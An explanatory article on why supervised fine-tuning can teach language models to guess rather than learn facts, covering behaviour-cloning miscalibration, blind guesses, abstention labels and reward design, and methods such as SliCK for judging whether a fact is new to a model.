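# Teaching a language model new facts versus teaching it to guess in supervised fine-tuning

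## What is the difference between teaching a fact and teaching a guess?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce written answers to given prompts. It follows pre-training and helps turn a system that merely continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a training pair: the question "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" and the answer "geneticist". The pair comes from EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions drawn from the public database Wikidata. The answer is correct, but that alone does not determine what a model learns from it.

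In pre-training, developers run a network over very large collections of text and train it to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model. On the view that Gekhman and colleagues' results support, a model picks up most of its factual knowledge at this stage. SFT applies the same kind of training signal to a much smaller body of text. For a question q whose answer consists of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the developers minimise the next-token loss:

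loss = −[log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + …]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the written answer, given everything before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers it computes with, to lower the loss. Any parameter change that makes "geneticist" more probable after that question lowers the loss.

If the base model has no information about Konopka, training may store the fact, so that the model can give Konopka's profession when asked again. How useful this is depends on how the model stores the fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "knowledge" for information that a model can use even when the wording differs from the training text. A model that answers "geneticist" only when the question is worded exactly as it was in training has memorised a string.

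Training may instead teach the model to guess. The model can learn from the pair that questions of this form are answered with a profession, without learning anything about Konopka. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the result a "blind guess", an answer that reflects the typical answers to unfamiliar questions and ignores which subject the question names. Base models already make errors that look like this. When Gekhman and colleagues asked their base model where Benedict is located (the expected answer is Hubbard County), its replies included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, which are all places but incorrect answers.

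Training may also disturb facts that the model already held. A network does not store each fact separately, so an update about one subject can change its answers about similar ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bergadena, a made-up town whose name combines Bergamo and Pasadena. After the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it starts giving wrong answers about real cities such as Milan.

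These outcomes can occur together. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard run, the model learned about 95% of the new facts in its training set. But its accuracy on old facts that the researchers had kept out of training fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, a drop that testing only the new facts would have missed.

### Why a correct label does not settle the outcome

The outcome depends partly on what the model learned before fine-tuning. If the base model already connects Konopka with genetics, the easiest way to lower the loss is to use that connection, and the pair mainly teaches the model to answer with one short noun and no preamble. If the connection is missing, training has to build it, and in the meantime the model can lower the loss more easily by learning to guess.

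An example with invented numbers shows how much a model can reduce its loss by learning to guess. Suppose the base model gives "geneticist" a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of about 6.9 (using natural logarithms). If the model learns only that the answer is a profession, and roughly how often each profession turns up, the probability might rise to one in fifty. The loss would then drop to about 3.9, even though the model has learned nothing about Konopka. Storing the fact would remove most of the remaining loss, but it takes a change specific to this one name, and the next pair needs another.

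Zucchet and colleagues observed a small network learn to guess before it learned facts. They trained it from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The network quickly learned how common each value was across the whole population. Its loss then plateaued at the level that an ideal guesser with no knowledge of any individual would reach. The plateau lasted for a time nearly proportional to the number of people, and only after it did the network begin to connect individuals with their attributes. The timing may not carry over to SFT on a large model, since this network was trained from scratch on artificial text. Still, the order suggests that training with a single loss and correct labels can teach the typical answer well before the individual one.

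A model's knowledge of a fact is also a matter of degree. When Gekhman and colleagues repeatedly asked their base model what Scott McGrew does for a living, its answers included film director, actor and musician, but sometimes the correct one, journalist. A training example about McGrew would be neither completely new nor completely familiar to that model. Researchers therefore estimate a model's knowledge by asking it the same question many times before fine-tuning.

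The outcome also depends on which parts of the model are trained. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it did not, then repeated the run on the same data with everything frozen except the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. The restricted model still learned to answer in the required format, but it learned about 1% of the new facts, compared with about 95% in the ordinary run. It finished with 93% accuracy on the old facts kept out of training, compared with 78% in the ordinary run.

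The same dataset can produce different models depending on how long training lasts, so inspecting the dataset alone isn't enough to predict the result. Gekhman and colleagues' model usually did best on questions outside the training data after five to ten passes, when it had fitted most of the examples it already knew and only a few of the unknown ones. By fifty passes, it had fitted all the examples of both kinds.

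### Two errors with one name

Most experiments on this subject use closed-book questions, which are factual questions the model must answer from its parameters, with no document to consult. These experiments study plausible but false statements about the world. They exclude another common kind of hallucination, in which a summary or answer contradicts a text the user supplied. Researchers use "hallucination" for two different errors that produce false statements about the world. Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning distinguishes these two errors.

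| Base model's answer | Fine-tuned model's answer | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The fact is still available |
| Correct | Wrong | Factual forgetting |
| Correct | "I don't know" | The model withholds what it knows |
| Wrong | Correct | The model learned the fact, or guessed well |
| Wrong | Wrong | An invented answer |
| Wrong | "I don't know" | Abstention where the model lacks the fact |

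Papers on fine-tuning use the word "hallucination" for different errors. Kang and colleagues use it for invented answers, and their standard case is a request for the biography of a little-known person. Zucchet and colleagues use it in a related sense, for overconfident predictions about people who never appeared in training. For Gekhman and colleagues, a hallucination is a wrong answer from the fine-tuned model to a question that the base model could answer. Kaplan and colleagues adopt this meaning and rename the error factual forgetting. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples affect one another, also lists the loss of earlier abilities and the confident fabrication of facts as separate harms of fine-tuning.

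"Forgetting" here means that a model no longer answers correctly, which doesn't establish that the fact is gone. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model may give a wrong answer while still encoding something about the right one, and they count these cases together with those where it encodes nothing. Kaplan and colleagues allow that the damage may be to recall, with the knowledge itself intact.

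A study that measures how much a model forgets does not directly measure how often it invents answers, and the reverse is also true. Gekhman and colleagues score their models by accuracy on a fixed test set of 10,481 questions, 3,462 of which the base model could not answer by their count. On those questions, a fine-tuned model gets no credit whether it invents an answer or says it doesn't know, so a change in how often it invents would hardly affect the score. A fall in the score comes almost entirely from questions the base model could have answered, which makes the score a reasonable measure of forgetting but a poor measure of invention. Kang and colleagues' experiments are better suited to measuring invention than forgetting. They sort questions by how unfamiliar they are to the base model and track how the fine-tuned model's type of answer changes as unfamiliarity grows. A model could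 switch from invented names to "I don't know" on the most unfamiliar questions without gaining or losing any facts.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know." A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A calibrated model can still make false statements. If it spreads its probability thinly over fifty professions for Konopka, it may be perfectly calibrated, but it will usually be wrong if it has to name one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that calibrated models must produce some hallucinations on certain classes of facts. Low confidence helps the person asking only if the model responds to it by abstaining or hedging, and a training set in which every question has a confident answer contains no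 examples of either.

### Schulman's conjecture

Gekhman and colleagues credit the worry about such training sets to several people, including Leo Gao, who published a post called *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* in 2021. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they cite the version that John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, gave in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. Schulman was then leading a team working on ChatGPT, according to the biography UC Berkeley EECS published for the event. The department's page for the event, titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a lecture on the methods behind ChatGPT. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported his argument under another title, *RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT*. These are very probably the same talk, because the chapter list for the Berkeley recording in Class Central's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers hallucination,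 a conceptual model, behaviour cloning and whether the model knows, much as The Decoder's account does.

In that account, Schulman pictures the network as containing a kind of knowledge graph of entities joined by facts. Fine-tuning teaches a function that operates on the graph and turns what it finds into words. For example, if the graph already contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model the behaviour of giving correct answers, but no new information.

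Now take a question that asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the film is missing from the graph, there is nothing to look up, and what the network learns is to answer although it does not know. Schulman's term for this sort of training is behaviour cloning: the model imitates the outputs of a demonstrator, whether or not it shares the demonstrator's knowledge. (The example is a little unlucky, because anyone who reads the question has a fair chance of guessing "Solo". Ron Konopka's profession would have served better.)

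The Decoder reports Schulman as saying that training on incorrect answers can also cause a network to withhold information. The plainest case would be a labeller who writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could have answered, which trains the model to withhold a fact it has. Labellers can teach a model either to guess or to withhold facts because they rely on what they know or can look up, and cannot see what is in the network. Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the answers. He predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but would also learn to hallucinate more often, because it contains fewer facts.

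If he is right, no single set of answers suits every model. "Solo" is a good target for a model that has read about the film, but "I don't know" may be better for one that has not.

Schulman argued from a picture of the model's knowledge as a graph, and The Decoder's account mentions no experiment that tested the argument. In a graph, a failed attempt to add one link does not harm the others, so the picture does not account for the damage that Bergadena does to Milan. The conjecture, as he put it, was about questions the model cannot answer, so it does not directly predict the error that Gekhman and colleagues later measured, which was failure on questions the model could answer. Connecting the two requires a further assumption that a habit of answering without knowledge spreads until it displaces recall even where the knowledge exists.

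Gekhman and colleagues think this is the likely explanation, since training on unknown facts of one type also hurt answers about quite different types. Kaplan and colleagues doubt it, because the forgetting almost disappeared when they replaced the name-like town names with random identifiers that were just as new to the model.

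## Why can a correct answer teach a model to guess?

Schulman's argument explains why a model might answer a question without knowing the answer, but not which answer it will give. Leo Gao addressed this with a more general argument in an earlier post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). He points out that the person a model imitates may know more than the model does, or less.

In Gao's example, a person with good common sense seldom needs to ask about everyday matters. A model with worse common sense should ask more often, but if it imitates the person perfectly, it will ask just as seldom. To predict what the person does next, it has to fill in the missing information from its own expectations. Gao argues that this is equivalent to guessing the information and then acting as confidently as if the model had observed it.

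### Averaging over what the model cannot see

The argument rests on an identity from probability theory, which Gao gives in a footnote:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is what the demonstrator writes, and h is the information the demonstrator has and the model lacks. P(h) is the model's estimate of how likely each possible value of h is. Since the model cannot see h, its best prediction is an average of what the demonstrator would write under each possible value, weighted by P(h). Sampling from this average gives the same results as drawing a value of h at random from P(h) and then writing what a demonstrator who knew that value would write.

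Suppose the question is where some obscure person was born, and the model gives London a 40% chance. A demonstrator who knows the birthplace always names it. To imitate this demonstrator, the model averages over the possible birthplaces, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, so it puts 40% on "London". It puts nothing on "I don't know", because the demonstrator would never write that, whatever the birthplace. A perfect imitator of a well-informed demonstrator therefore never abstains, however little it knows.

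This behaviour is the optimum of the training objective, so further optimisation will not remove it. Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models. He also thought it was hard to notice, because if the developers forget to supply some piece of information, the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". Adding demonstrators who sometimes admit ignorance has limited benefit, because the model learns to say "I don't know" on the questions that stumped the demonstrators, which may not be the ones it cannot answer.

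A mismatch also arises when the model knows more than its demonstrator. The model will gather information it does not need, then discard it so that its decisions match the demonstrator's. The two can also differ in ability. Gao imagines a person and a model that see the same sum and can both use a calculator for a small penalty. If the model is worse at mental arithmetic, imitating the person will make it use the calculator too rarely.

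The word "miscalibrated" in Gao's title describes the model's behaviour. The model's probabilities may be well calibrated, but it writes "London" without hedging, as someone who had looked it up would.

### Imitators that never see the safe option

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) had already proved a formal version of the averaging result in work on agents in simulated environments. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, they show that a student trained to imitate a better-informed teacher learns the teacher's average behaviour across all situations that look the same to the student. They call the difference between the student's and the teacher's behaviour the "imitation gap".

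One of their examples shows how the gap can lower a student's return. An agent faces four doors. The first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the other two hide a penalty of 2, and their positions change each round. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and goes straight to it. A student that imitates the teacher without knowing this picks one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average return of −2/3. It would do better to learn the combination and collect 1 every time, but the teacher never touches the locked door, so imitation never teaches the student to open it. In question answering, "I don't know" is the safe option that a teacher who knows the answer never demonstrates. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about exploration, which an expert who can already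 see everything has no reason to demonstrate.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) also derives Gao's identity, and examines what happens after a model guesses. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model trained on records of the expert learns that each box is equally likely to be opened and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The correct probability is still one half, but the model treats its own random choice as though it were the expert's informed one.

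Language models can make the same error because they write one token at a time and condition each token on the ones before it. In an illustration of a longer answer from Kang and colleagues' paper, a fine-tuned model describes Edith Wilson, whose husband was Woodrow Wilson, as the wife of Lyndon Johnson and adds that the couple married in 1934. Johnson married a different woman that year, so the date fits him better than it fits Edith Wilson. One example cannot establish the mechanism, but this is what one would expect if the model based the date on its first guess.

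*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls imitation learning the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models are trained. The comparison with doors and boxes is imperfect, however, because the prize moves between rounds, so the agent has nothing to memorise. A person's birthplace stays the same, and a model that sees the question often enough can store the answer. Averaging therefore describes what a model does with a training question before it has stored the fact, and what it may do with new questions afterwards.

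### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to fine-tuning. They define the blind guess as the one prediction that gives the lowest total loss across all the unfamiliar examples together:

P_unf(y) = argmin over P of Σᵢ L(P(y), sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. L is the loss, y is a possible response, and sᵢ is the supervision for example i, which in SFT is the written answer. The guess is blind because the question does not appear in the loss. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that the model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and falls back on it when it is given other unfamiliar questions.

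With the ordinary SFT loss, the best blind guess is simply the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. Call those frequencies f and the model's prediction p. The average loss is then

−Σ f(y) log p(y) = H(f) + KL(f ‖ p)

H(f) is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how varied they are, and it does not depend on p. KL(f ‖ p) measures how far the prediction is from the frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when p equals f, so the minimum loss is H(f). The small network of Zucchet and colleagues plateaued at this loss before it learned anything about individuals.

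Suppose a training set contains 100 questions about the birthplaces of people unknown to the model. The correct answer is London for 40 of them, Paris for 30, and 10 each for Rome, Madrid and Vienna. The table shows the loss for some predictions the model could make, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

| Prediction | Average loss per question |
|---|---|
| 20% for each city, for everyone | 1.61 |
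| 90% London and 2.5% for each other city, for everyone | 2.26 |
| 40% London, 30% Paris, 10% for each other city, for everyone | 1.42 |
| The right city for each person, with certainty | 0 |

A model that can't tell the people apart gets its lowest possible loss by matching the frequencies. A model that is overconfident in London does worse than one with no preference, because its loss is very high on the 60 questions where London is wrong.

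The loss is computed on probabilities, but a user sees only an answer. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it answers "London" for all 100 people and is right about 40 of them. If it samples from its distribution, it will be right about 28 on average. The answer comes without a hedge in both cases because the 100 training answers, all of them correct, contained none.

Now relabel all 100 questions "I don't know". A single constant reply then fits every example, and the loss falls from 1.42 to zero without the model learning anything about anyone. (Labelling them all "London" would also bring the loss to zero, but it would be false for 60 people, whereas "I don't know" is true of the model in every case.)

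The guesses are random in that they do not depend on the person. Swapping one unfamiliar name for another leaves the probabilities unchanged, with London still four times as likely as Vienna. The guesses are plausible because the model has learned something true about the group. Answering "London" is right twice as often as picking one of the five cities with equal probability.

A fine-tuned model is better described as having a separate blind guess for each type of question, which partial knowledge can then shift. Taken literally, the formula describes one distribution for every unfamiliar question, so a model would sometimes answer "London" when asked for a profession. But fine-tuned models can tell what kind of answer a question calls for. They can also take hints from a name, and might put more weight on Rome for someone called Giovanni.

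### Changing the guess by changing the labels

If this account is right, changing the answers to the unfamiliar training examples should change what the model says about other unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, by varying those answers and keeping the other training details fixed. To score how unfamiliar each question was, they gave the base model a few worked examples before fine-tuning and measured how badly it did on the question.

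One set of tests used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In the first training set, the answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter. That result alone would be weak evidence that fine-tuning had taught the model how to guess, since any model unable to answer might do the same. The other model's predictions moved towards half B and half C, even when the correct answer was A or D, and it had learned this fallback from the unfamiliar questions in its training set.

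The results are averages over many questions, and averages alone don't show how the model treats each question. A model that gave B and C equal probability on every question would produce the same average as one that confidently picked B for half the questions and C for the other half. Kang and colleagues also plot the spread around the averages.

For free-form answers they used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, and compared three ways of labelling the same kind of data:

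- When every example had its true answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- When the unfamiliar examples said "I don't know" and the familiar ones kept their true answers, the model mostly answered familiar questions correctly and increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones.
- When the same number of "I don't know" labels fell on examples chosen at random, the model's tendency to abstain did not rise with unfamiliarity.

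The comparison with random placement is the most informative. Both models saw the same number of abstention examples, so that number cannot explain the difference. The difference came from whether the abstention labels were on questions whose answers the base model didn't know. Llama 2 must also have had some usable signal of whether a question was familiar, or it could not have learned to abstain on the right ones.

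The TriviaQA test supports a weaker claim than the MMLU test does. Kang and colleagues sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", which is enough to show that the labels control whether a model guesses. These categories do not show that the wrong answers follow the frequencies of the unfamiliar training answers, as they would in the birthplace example.

### When guessing pays

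Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores for its own outputs. Gao expected it to push models towards calibration, because overconfidence would reduce their reward. Kang and colleagues' RL experiments show that this effect depends on how the reward function scores abstentions.

They let the model either answer or abstain, on both MMLU and TriviaQA. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3 in every run. Under one scheme abstaining also earned −3, and under the other it earned 0. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected reward for answering is

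2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

Answering has an expected reward of 5p − 3, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. When abstaining earns 0, answering is better only if p is above 0.6. When abstaining earns −3, answering is better whenever p is above zero. A blind guess among four options has an expected reward of −1.75, and guessing "London" in the birthplace example has an expected reward of −1. Both are worse than 0 but better than −3, so a model that maximised its expected reward would abstain in the first case and guess in the second.

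As questions became less familiar, the models trained with a 3-point penalty for abstaining guessed more often, while those trained without one abstained more often. So RL can teach guessing as effectively as SFT can if the reward penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer.

RL also favours a different guess from SFT. SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of answers, whereas expected reward is highest when the model always gives the single best reply, so in the birthplace example RL would favour always answering "London" over giving a mixture of cities. The MMLU runs could hardly show this difference, because no letter is a much better blind guess than another when the correct answers are spread about evenly.

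Before RL, Kang and colleagues used SFT to train the base model to abstain about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. This was probably necessary, because RL can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes produces, and a model fine-tuned only on confident answers might never produce "I don't know". The results therefore show how the reward changes an existing tendency to abstain, but not whether RL would create that tendency in a model without one.

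### Blind guesses in the grader

Many RL systems take their scores from a reward model, a second network that rates answers. Reward models are fine-tuned language models, so they can also learn to guess blindly. Kang and colleagues tested this too, training reward models to score correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Half of the familiar training examples were correct and half were wrong. When all the unfamiliar examples were correct, the scores for unfamiliar test answers drifted towards 1, whether or not the answers were true. When all the unfamiliar examples were wrong, the scores drifted towards 0.

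A reward model that gives high scores to claims it does not recognise is poorly suited to training factual writing, because it rewards invented details. Kang and colleagues reasoned that a reward model that errs towards low scores would do less harm. To build one, they sampled answers from Llama 2 7B, the base model for the reward model itself, and labelled them for accuracy. Llama's answers are mostly false where it lacks knowledge, so most of the unfamiliar examples in this training set have low scores. They call the result a conservative reward model. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that can make true claims that Llama cannot recognise as true.

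They used each grader to train a model to write short biographies and summaries of book and film plots. An automated checker called FActScore counted the true and false claims in the output. The table gives the average share of claims that were true.

| Training method | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
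| SFT, then RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative grader stated about as many true facts as the one trained with the standard grader and many fewer false ones, so its higher share of true claims did not come just from writing less. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model invented a yellow dog and its owner, a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative grader described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and only partly wrong.

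FActScore also supplied the labels for both reward models, so some of the gain over plain SFT may come from learning what FActScore tends to score highly. This should affect the comparison between the two reward models less, since both were trained on FActScore labels.

### How far the result carries

The conference version of the paper, published in 2025, repeats the TriviaQA experiments on another open model, Mistral 7B, and finds the same pattern with both SFT and RL, so the pattern is probably not specific to Llama 2. But the same team ran both sets of experiments, and both models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters. A much larger model would answer more of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, and might be better at identifying the ones it can't answer, so these results don't show how often current systems guess.

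*PRISM* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination during SFT, still describes the problem much as Gao and Schulman did. It also cites 2024 work by Ghosal and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can make a model pay less attention to the particular subject of a question, and so give a plausible generic answer even when it has the relevant knowledge.

Zucchet and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model falls back on typical answers. They tested their network on invented people absent from its training data. Once the network began to learn facts about the people in that data, its predictions about the unseen people stopped matching how often each value occurred overall. It gave wrong values too confidently, though less confidently than it answered about people it had seen.

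The two findings may describe different stages of training. In the birthplace example, the 40/30/10 split is the best prediction only for a model that cannot tell the 100 people apart. If the model memorises all 100 birthplaces, its loss approaches zero, and nothing in the training data keeps its prediction for a 101st person close to those frequencies. Kang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones frozen, and this may have limited how much their models memorised. If this explanation is right, longer training on unfamiliar facts would make the model's guesses confident and no longer in line with the frequencies, so its probabilities would not reliably show when it is guessing.

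Kaplan and colleagues' evidence for interference concerns facts the model already had, and leaves these findings about unfamiliar questions standing.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account is meant for entirely unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar. Their own training sets also contained many partly familiar questions. On TriviaQA, they counted an example as unfamiliar if the base model got more than six of twelve attempts wrong, so the model could have been right five times. On MMLU, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model's loss on the correct letter was above 0.36, so the model could have given the right answer a probability of 69%.

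## How can one tell whether a fact is new to a model?

Kang and colleagues' loose cut-offs are good enough for ordering questions from easier to harder. A study of how learning new facts affects a model needs a stricter test, because an example that only reinforces a fact the model partly knows would make the effect of new facts harder to measure. Researchers can't read a list of facts directly from a network's parameters, so they have to infer what a model knows from its answers, its probabilities or its internal activity.

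### Asking 170 times

Gekhman and colleagues call their version of the repeated-question approach SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge.

A base model may not answer a bare question, so each prompt begins with four worked examples of the same type. One prompt, for instance, gives the professions of Nicolas Roeg (film director), Maurice Blondel (philosopher) and two other people before the question about Ron Konopka's work. The choice of examples can change the answer, so the researchers use ten random sets of four. With each set, they collect one greedy answer, where the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, where it draws each token at random from the 40 most probable.

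They sample at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At 0.5, the model squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to one, so a token that was one-tenth as likely as another becomes one-hundredth as likely.

This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers for each fact, or more than 15 million answers for the whole dataset. An answer is correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. The table shows how the results determine a fact's category and what share of EntityQuestions facts falls into each.

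| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
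| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The first three categories together make up the known examples. (The paper's counts for the training questions give slightly different shares: 24, 25, 17 and 34%.)

The share of Unknown questions varies widely by type. In the training data, about 5% of questions asking which country something is in are Unknown, compared with 53% of those about birthplaces and 54% of those about where someone was educated. The model may know more about countries, but it is also more likely to guess a country correctly because there are far fewer countries than towns.

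### Asking whether an answer is true

Another approach is to show the model the correct answer and ask whether it is right. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, called P(True), in 2022 to have models assess their own answers. The prompt gives a question, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", and the score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Gekhman and colleagues applied it to the reference answers instead and treated a fact as unknown if its score fell below a threshold.

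"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" compares SliCK with P(True) by accuracy after fine-tuning, because there was no independent record of what the model knew. The training data contained none of the test facts, so a fine-tuned model should still fail on facts the model hadn't known. On the questions SliCK labeled Unknown, none of the fine-tuned models in the paper's comparison of categories scored above 3.2%. When the P(True) threshold was set to mark the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model answered many more of the marked questions correctly. SliCK also did worse with fewer than ten prompts.

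The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and its measure, accuracy after fine-tuning, favours SliCK. SliCK and this measure both depend on whether the model can produce an answer, while P(True) depends on whether it recognises one. If a model recognises a fact but never produces it, SliCK counts the fact as Unknown, and the Unknown category looks purer when the model still fails to produce the fact after fine-tuning.

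### How often the labels are wrong

A model may produce a fact so rarely that the test misses it. If each sampled answer has a probability p of being correct, and the samples are independent, the chance of getting no correct answer in n samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces a fact 1% of the time, the chance of missing it in 160 samples is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%. With only one prompt and 16 samples, the chance would be 85%. The ten greedy answers hardly help, because an answer with a 1% chance is seldom the model's most likely answer.

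Real samples are not independent, since the 16 answers from one prompt share the same four examples. Suppose the model produces a fact 10% of the time under one in ten of the possible prompts and never under the others. The fact's average rate is still 1%, but the chance of missing it rises to about 43%. Ten prompts with 16 samples each are therefore more likely to reveal the fact than one prompt with 160 samples.

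Exact matching also rejects some correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the correct answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. If a model always words the correct answer differently from the reference, all 170 sampled answers will fail to match, and more sampling won't help.

The opposite error is to count a guess as knowledge. A blind guess that is right 5% of the time has only a 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 0.03%, chance of failing all 160 attempts, so the fact almost always counts as known even though the model has no information about the subject. The paper infers from an occasional correct answer that the model must have some association with the fact, but the model could be guessing from the typical answers.

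Even the HighlyKnown category can include guesses. If a model's greedy answer is London whenever it doesn't know a person's birthplace, it will be correct every time for people who were born in London.

More sampling reduces one error and increases the other. With 320 samples, the chance of missing a fact that the model produces 1% of the time falls from 20% to 4%, but the chance that a guess with a 1% chance of being right counts as known rises from 80% to 96%. To tell such a fact from a guess, one would need to know both how many answers are correct and how often the model gives the same answer about other people.

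Gekhman and colleagues estimate from the 3.2% figure that at most about 3% of the Unknown examples are mislabelled. The estimate covers only facts that the model can produce after fine-tuning, so it leaves out any that the model holds but still fails to produce.

### Claims inside long answers

A long answer can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts, so a single label for the whole answer would be misleading. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) split the answers in a training set into short factual claims. They estimate the model's uncertainty about each claim using claim-conditioned probability, a measure from Fadeeva and colleagues (2024).

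At each token of a claim, the method takes the model's most probable alternatives. A second model judges whether each alternative would preserve the claim's meaning, contradict it, or do neither. The scores are then

token score = P(preserving) / [P(preserving) + P(contradicting)]

claim uncertainty = 1 − the product of the token scores

In an invented example, a model writes the claim "She was born in London". After "born in", it gives London a probability of 30%, Paris 20%, Rome 10% and "poverty" 40%. Paris and Rome contradict the claim, but "poverty" doesn't name a birthplace, so the method ignores it. The score for "London" is therefore 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.5. If all the other tokens score 1, the uncertainty of the claim is 0.5. The plain probability of 30% would understate the model's confidence, because it is lowered by the chance that the sentence would not have named a birthplace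 at all.

Wu and colleagues count a claim as uncertain if its score is above the 75th percentile for the dataset. About a quarter of the claims are therefore labeled uncertain, however much the model knows. The label depends on how a claim ranks within its dataset, so it does not establish that any particular fact is new to the model.

They also tested how well the measure predicts whether claims in their fine-tuned models' own answers are true. Even with the best threshold, the average of its accuracy on true claims and on false ones was around 62%, compared with 50% for chance. This tests whether uncertainty predicts error, not whether it detects unfamiliar facts, but the result gives little reason to treat the score as a precise measure of knowledge.

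Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, object that the measure is sensitive to a claim's wording and position. A claim late in an answer may look certain because earlier sentences have already given it away. They take each claim out of its answer and ask the base model about it directly:

1. A stronger model splits the written answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
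2. It writes five different questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The stronger model judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.

The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. One supporting answer isn't enough because the question might have given it away. Some contradictions are allowed because a vague question can have several good answers. The claims can include knowledge that an answer relies on but doesn't state, such as the syllable pattern of a haiku.

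Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,467 written answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. The answers contained 39,853 claims that needed factual knowledge, and 79.4% of them counted as known to Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters.

This test and SliCK make opposite kinds of error. The table gives the chance that each would count a fact as known, assuming that answers are independent and that every wrong answer contradicts the claim. The SliCK figures consider only the 160 sampled answers.

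| Chance that one answer is correct | Known under SliCK | Known under the repeated-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | Almost never |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | Almost never |
| 50% | Almost always | 10% |
| 90% | Almost always | 95% |

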